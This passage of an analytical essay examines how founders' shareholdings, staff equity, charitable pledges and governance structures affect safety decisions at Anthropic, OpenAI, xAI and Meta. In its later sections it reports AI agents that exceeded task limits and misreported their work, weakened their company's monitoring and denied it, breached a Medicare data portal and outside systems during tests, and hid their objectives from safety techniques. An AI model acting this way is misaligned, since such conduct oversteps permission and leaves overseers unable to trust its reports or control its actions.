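On the other hand, a person who gives for the sake of others has reason to count harm to them. In the earlier example of an untested product, an ordinary investor could ignore most of the $500 billion of harm, but a consistent philanthropist couldn't. The promise's effect on safety is therefore unpredictable, because it depends on whether the founder's concern for others extends to people a launch might hurt, which can't be determined from a shareholding.

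A completed gift is easier to interpret than a promised one. Dario Amodei has moved 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his original holding, into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that distribute money later on the donor's advice. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them. Giving shares away now immediately reduces the donor's exposure to the share price, while a founder who promises to give in ten years is left hoping for a high price until then. Canelakes reports that the shares fell from $97.17 to $88.91 on their second day of trading. That fall cut the value of the promised gifts by about $11 billion.

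Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares without losing control. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that a founder keeps a say over the Class F share as long as they hold 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing. After gifts of 80%, the seven founders would own about 2% of the company and still have just over half of the general votes, about 25 times their ownership share. Research on founder control links a widening gap between votes and ownership to worse results for shareholders, but insiders in those companies had usually sold their shares and kept the money.

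Under the same rule, a founder who borrowed against their stock would keep their say over the Class F share even if a lender seized most of that stock, so they would have less to fear from a margin call than Taiwan's controlling shareholders did. The US rules on disclosing pledges may not cover the five founders who aren't executive officers, unless they are directors, even though each has as much say over the Class F share as the Amodeis.

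Anthropic has also tied some of its giving to its share price. It put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as the news site TechCrunch reported, the next addition becomes possible at about $124.50 a share. The fund would then hold about $105 billion of stock, and the addition could be worth more than $40 billion. For anyone at Anthropic who cares about the fund, this is much like a price target in an executive pay plan, although the board doesn't have to make the addition.

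### What Sam Altman owns

By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no direct equity in the company, and its nonprofit parent reported paying him $76,001 in 2023. Changes in OpenAI's value therefore have almost no direct effect on his wealth. If financial exposure to the company were the main reason AI leaders took risks or concealed problems, Altman should be among the most careful and candid of them.

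Sam Altman has invested in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI or benefit from its growth. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2024 that his investments were worth at least $2.8 billion. He owned nearly 9% of Reddit before it went public that year, and Reddit's shares rose by about 10% after it agreed in May 2024 to license its content to OpenAI. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal. Altman has also invested heavily in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that hopes to sell electricity, which AI data centres need in large amounts.

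These investments create different incentives from OpenAI shares. Someone who owns part of a supplier can gain when OpenAI overpays it, while an OpenAI shareholder would lose. Independent directors can review each contract, as they did with Reddit's. They would find it harder to correct for a general financial interest in the AI industry growing fast, and OpenAI's accounts wouldn't show how large that interest was.

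Other OpenAI executives own large stakes. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his stake was worth close to $30 billion. By that figure, he gains or loses about $300 million with each 1% change in OpenAI's value, more than any Anthropic founder does with a 1% change in Anthropic's. Armstrong and colleagues' results on misreporting suggest that a board shouldn't be much reassured by the chief executive's lack of shares if the people who advise him own so many.

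The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026. During the case, former board members testified that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026). If they were right, having no equity didn't make him candid with his board. But the evidence is contested. A law firm that reviewed Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or finances, and that his conduct didn't require his removal.

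The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI and appoints its directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. It also received the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest.

Unlike the OpenAI foundation's stake, the share held by Anthropic's trust has no claim on profits. The foundation's directors don't gain personally from its stake, but each 1% change in OpenAI's value, at the 2025 price, raises or lowers what their charity has to spend by about $1.3 billion. They face the same dilemma as a founder who has promised to give shares away. Jesse Fried, one of the two researchers who wrote about Ben & Jerry's, argues that the restructuring didn't solve OpenAI's underlying governance problem.

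### When the staff own the shares

A leader who owns no shares still depends on people who do. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review article, argues that a board with a social mission can struggle to keep to it when the company relies on investors and highly paid staff who want profits. The board may have the legal power to slow down, but it can't develop or even test a model if its engineers leave.

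On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors who removed him did not need investors' approval, and most had no stake in the company. But the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

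Suppose an employee with a salary of $300,000 had $3 million of shares to sell. If the sale collapsed and the shares later proved worthless, the employee would lose the equivalent of ten years' salary, which no plausible bonus for safety work would make up for. A few hundred such employees could put a lot of pressure on a board, regardless of what the chief executive owned.

The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The board had told staff very little about its reasons, many of them admired Altman, and it is hard to refuse to sign a letter when nearly all of one's colleagues have. Some feared that the company would fall apart and its mission would fail. Microsoft also offered to match their pay, which reduced what they would lose by leaving, but didn't necessarily cover the loss on shares they already held. A researcher could compare how quickly employees with large and small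 holdings signed, but would need private records of who owned what.

Anthropic's staff may be able to exert the same kind of influence more directly, if Mowshowitz is right that they and the founders can together overrule the trust. Many also have charitable reasons to want a high share price. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they donate, three for one for longer-serving employees. If the shares a longer-serving employee has pledged rise in value by $100, charities stand to receive $400 more.

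Funding conditions can also put pressure on a company, regardless of its leaders' personal shareholdings. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of Anthropic's funding depend on revenue targets. Even a chief executive who had given away all their shares would have to consider how a long safety delay might affect that funding.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

If staff shares are a problem, companies could pay cash instead to the people who evaluate a model's risks. Suppose an evaluator holds $5 million of company stock and finds a flaw that would delay a launch and lower the share price by 5%. Reporting it would cost the evaluator $250,000, while an evaluator paid the same amount in salary would lose nothing. This applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy for work that is hard to measure.

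Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to replacing evaluators' stock with cash. A company that replaced $1 million of stock a year for each of 200 evaluators would spend $200 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that pace the change would use about 0.6% of its annual revenue.

Paying evaluators only in cash would make them harder to keep. Unvested shares give staff a reason to stay, and someone who understands how a particular model fails is difficult to replace. Evaluators would also see colleagues of similar ability become far richer when the share price rose, and the best might transfer to product teams. A company could defer some of the cash for several years, which would reward staying without tying pay to the share price. The deferred cash would still depend on the company surviving, but evaluators ought to worry about that risk.

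Paying evaluators in cash also leaves them with any shares they already own. An engineer who moves to the evaluation team after five years may hold millions of dollars in stock, so the company would have to let them sell or exchange it, perhaps before other employees could. Even an evaluator without shares may want a promotion from a manager who owns many. The proposal would work best if evaluators reported to directors or trustees who had no financial interest in the launch date.

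Removing a chief executive's shares is a weaker remedy, partly because a leader without shares loses little money if a failed product ruins the company. That leader may also still want power, fame or a place in history, and being first to build a powerful AI system could bring all of those. These rewards don't appear in a proxy statement, and a board can't adjust them by changing the pay plan.

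## What AI companies have done and said so far

AI developers publish much less about what they spend on safety than about what they pay their leaders. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of safety grades, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but did not say how large they were.

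OpenAI made one of the few specific promises in July 2023, when it said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has since committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, with at least $1 billion due within a year, but that commitment doesn't measure how much computing power OpenAI gives its own safety staff.

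### What the safety grades measure

Little is known about spending, so the grades are the most useful comparison available. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. They graded each company against a fixed standard, and the institute averaged the results.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
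|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The grades depend partly on how open a company is. The experts relied mostly on public information and couldn't verify what companies told them, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which xAI didn't do for the first time since the first edition. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

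Comparing these grades with leaders' shareholdings would also be partly circular. The governance grade takes into account whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's controlling charity may raise their grades whatever the companies do. The grades for risk assessment and current harms largely avoid this problem, and they put the five US developers in much the same order.

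### Decisions that cost the companies something

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one on staying within the limits of a task and the other on reporting what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

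OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that it expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). But it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The decision therefore probably delayed its sale of a better model by several weeks. Customers also have reasons to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so caution and commercial interest may both have favored cancelling the model.

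OpenAI has also put off its stock market listing. It filed confidentially in June, but *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in September Sam Altman said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given safety concerns. A delay spares OpenAI the pressure of a daily share price, but it also lets the company avoid publishing its accounts and risks. Altman later said that OpenAI was ready to grow more slowly than it could. These statements fit his lack of equity. But Dina reports that when an interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true".

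Anthropic's founders each own stock worth about $20 billion, and their company has made costly decisions too. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write programs to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave up general sales of the model, but launched a safeguarded model of the same class about two months later. Widespread crime using Mythos could have ruined the company, so long-term shareholders had good reason to support the restriction.

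Anthropic's dispute with the US military is a harder test, because much of the benefit of its refusal went to people outside the company. Anthropic wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The refusal may also have won it customers and staff, and nobody has published an estimate of the net cost. The index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's other military work.

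### Weaker pledges and late warnings

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached dangerous limits. Some of the companies said their response would depend on what competitors did. Critics cited in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an online forum about charity and ethics, accuse Anthropic of removing several commitments without openly acknowledging it.

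Anthropic also loosened some safeguards shortly before its listing. In September 2026 it said its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity sessions about 60% less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, which was warning customers that its own safeguards might block legitimate work.

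Stein's model predicts this kind of pressure when a company is about to sell shares. But the change may instead have removed false alarms, such as blocking a nurse's question about drug doses, which would be an improvement. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many harmful requests got through before and after the change.

xAI has the weakest record of the five US developers. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted messages praising Hitler, and xAI launched a new version the next day. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and tightened the rules further after regulators in several countries objected.

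SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode bring heightened risks, including exploitative images made without consent. It was still offering both modes when it made this disclosure. Most of the harm from such images falls on the people shown in them, not on shareholders such as Elon Musk.

OpenAI's record is poor in one important case. In June 2026 one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Altman's shareholdings can't explain the delay, and how serious it was depends partly on when OpenAI learned of the breach. In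 its survey answers, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside authority when tests showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk.

OpenAI has nonetheless published a lot about its agents' failures. By mid-October it had described 19 cases, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. In two later cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own monitoring, and one falsely denied it. OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Publishing such cases is candid, because the details could put off customers. But only OpenAI knows how many cases it left out, and a rival that publishes fewer may be looking less hard for them.

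### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus devotes more space to risk than Meta's or SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages (28%), while SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250 (at most 15%).

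The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure whether they behave as intended. It also said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. If so, compulsory insurance, one remedy for Shavell's judgment-proof problem, would work poorly for the worst cases.

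The most informative disclosure is that four of Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight.

Critics say the filing still plays down the danger. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and impersonally, treats most problems of controlling AI as routine, and understates its willingness to pay for safety. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, which is much starker than saying it "could" pose such a risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers what investors might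 lose but contains little about everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

The second objection concerns securities law, which requires companies to describe risks to the investment. Shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about, so lawyers have good reason to list as many as possible, which makes the length of the list a weak sign of candour. But a false or misleading prospectus can be very expensive, and The State of AI, a small news site, argues that this makes a warning in a prospectus more meaningful than one in an interview. Both arguments seem right. The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic's management takes these risks seriously, though it is poor evidence of how large management thinks they are.

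### Claims that outside tests contradicted

In November 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI hadn't yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported. This was candid from someone who loses billions of dollars with each 1% fall in SpaceX's share price, but outside testers would soon have found the gap anyway. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, which nobody could yet check. In 2025 he had said that Grok 5 would be out by the end of that year.

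Some AI test scores have been much lower when outsiders repeated the tests. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. The research group Epoch AI, which created the test, tried the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a system that customers couldn't buy, with a different version of the model and more computing power. The set of problems had also changed, so OpenAI's figure wasn't necessarily false.

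The same month, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, and mentioned this in its announcement. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

Both companies' figures were flattering, although Mark Zuckerberg has a huge stake in Meta and Altman has almost none in OpenAI. Two cases are too few to show how often either company exaggerates, but they suggest that a company can exaggerate even when its leader owns almost no shares. Researchers want credit, sales staff want customers, and companies that raise money often need good news.

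### Enforcement and lawsuits

US regulators have mostly pursued small companies whose claims were easy to disprove. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about using AI. In 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million. They said human workers completed purchases that the company claimed to automate. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed the tool was 98% accurate, but the commission said it was 53% accurate in tests.

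Shareholders have brought more securities class actions related to AI. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks such cases, counted seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. In June 2025, shareholders sued Apple, saying it had misled them about how soon an improved version of its Siri assistant would be ready.

These counts are a poor measure of dishonesty. Like SEC actions over accounts, they leave out exaggeration that nobody notices. More companies also talk about AI each year, which would increase the number of suits even if honesty didn't change. Investors in unlisted companies such as OpenAI rarely bring this kind of case. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as sales talk, so companies face the least legal risk over forecasts that are hardest to check.

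### When a warning is also an advertisement

A warning about AI can make a product look better, because a system that could help bring down a power grid must be very capable. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

Suppose investors think an AI company has a 5% chance of becoming worthless and will otherwise be worth $1 trillion, so they value it at $950 billion. Its leader then sincerely warns that its next model could be dangerous. Investors now put the chance of ruin at 7%, but they also conclude that the technology is more powerful than they thought, and expect the company to be worth $1.05 trillion if it avoids ruin. They now value it at about $977 billion, so the warning has made its leader richer.

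Anthropic's listing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its shares rose 17% on the first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The warnings didn't put off enough investors to prevent a successful sale, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

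Marketing does not fully explain the companies' warnings about AI. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos and found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, though it was less sure about the practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's warning therefore had some basis, whether or not it helped sales. Some of the starkest warnings have come from people with less to gain. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry over safety. A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

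Calls for a slowdown are less convincing than reports of specific failures. Days after filing confidentially for its listing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that other developers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have taken similar positions. A company risks little by supporting a pause that applies equally to its rivals, especially if it doubts that they will ever agree. By contrast, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at describing its own actions, it gave customers no reason to think the model was more useful.

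### Why a few companies can't isolate the effect of pay

Of the five US developers in the index, Meta and xAI have the lowest overall grades, and they are also the only two where one founder can outvote everyone else. This could be a coincidence rather than an effect of founder control. If two of the five companies share a trait unrelated to safety, there is a one in ten chance that they will be the bottom two, and someone who checked seven such traits would have about an even chance of finding at least one match. The companies differ in other ways too. Meta and xAI both have close ties to a social network, for example, and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

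Founder control alone doesn't explain changes in the rankings either. Between the last two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while each company's founder kept a voting majority.

Regulation explains some of the companies' conduct. The institute found that companies were publishing fuller safety frameworks as US and European legal deadlines approached, and its reviewers attributed Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese rules. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model within days of its release, citing national security. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the government's power to do this as a risk for investors. A developer that expects such orders has a reason to be careful, or at least to look careful, however it pays its leaders.

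Competition is the most natural explanation for the weakened pledges, since four companies with very different owners all weakened theirs. Financial commitments add to the pressure. Mills reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, which is roughly 11 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Its customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can, so it could hardly afford to halt sales for long.

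Customers can push AI companies towards more safety or less. Businesses want agents that follow instructions, which may have encouraged OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but they also complain about safeguards that interrupt their work. Anthropic emphasises safety to attract business customers, so its better grades could reflect its sales strategy, its founders' views, or both.

Leaders' beliefs probably matter a great deal, but they don't reliably predict conduct. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and founded xAI the same year. Beliefs can also affect pay. A founder who worries about AI may choose both an unusual ownership structure and more testing, in which case the two would be correlated even if the structure had no effect on testing. Five companies are too few for the kind of matching that Armstrong and colleagues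 used.
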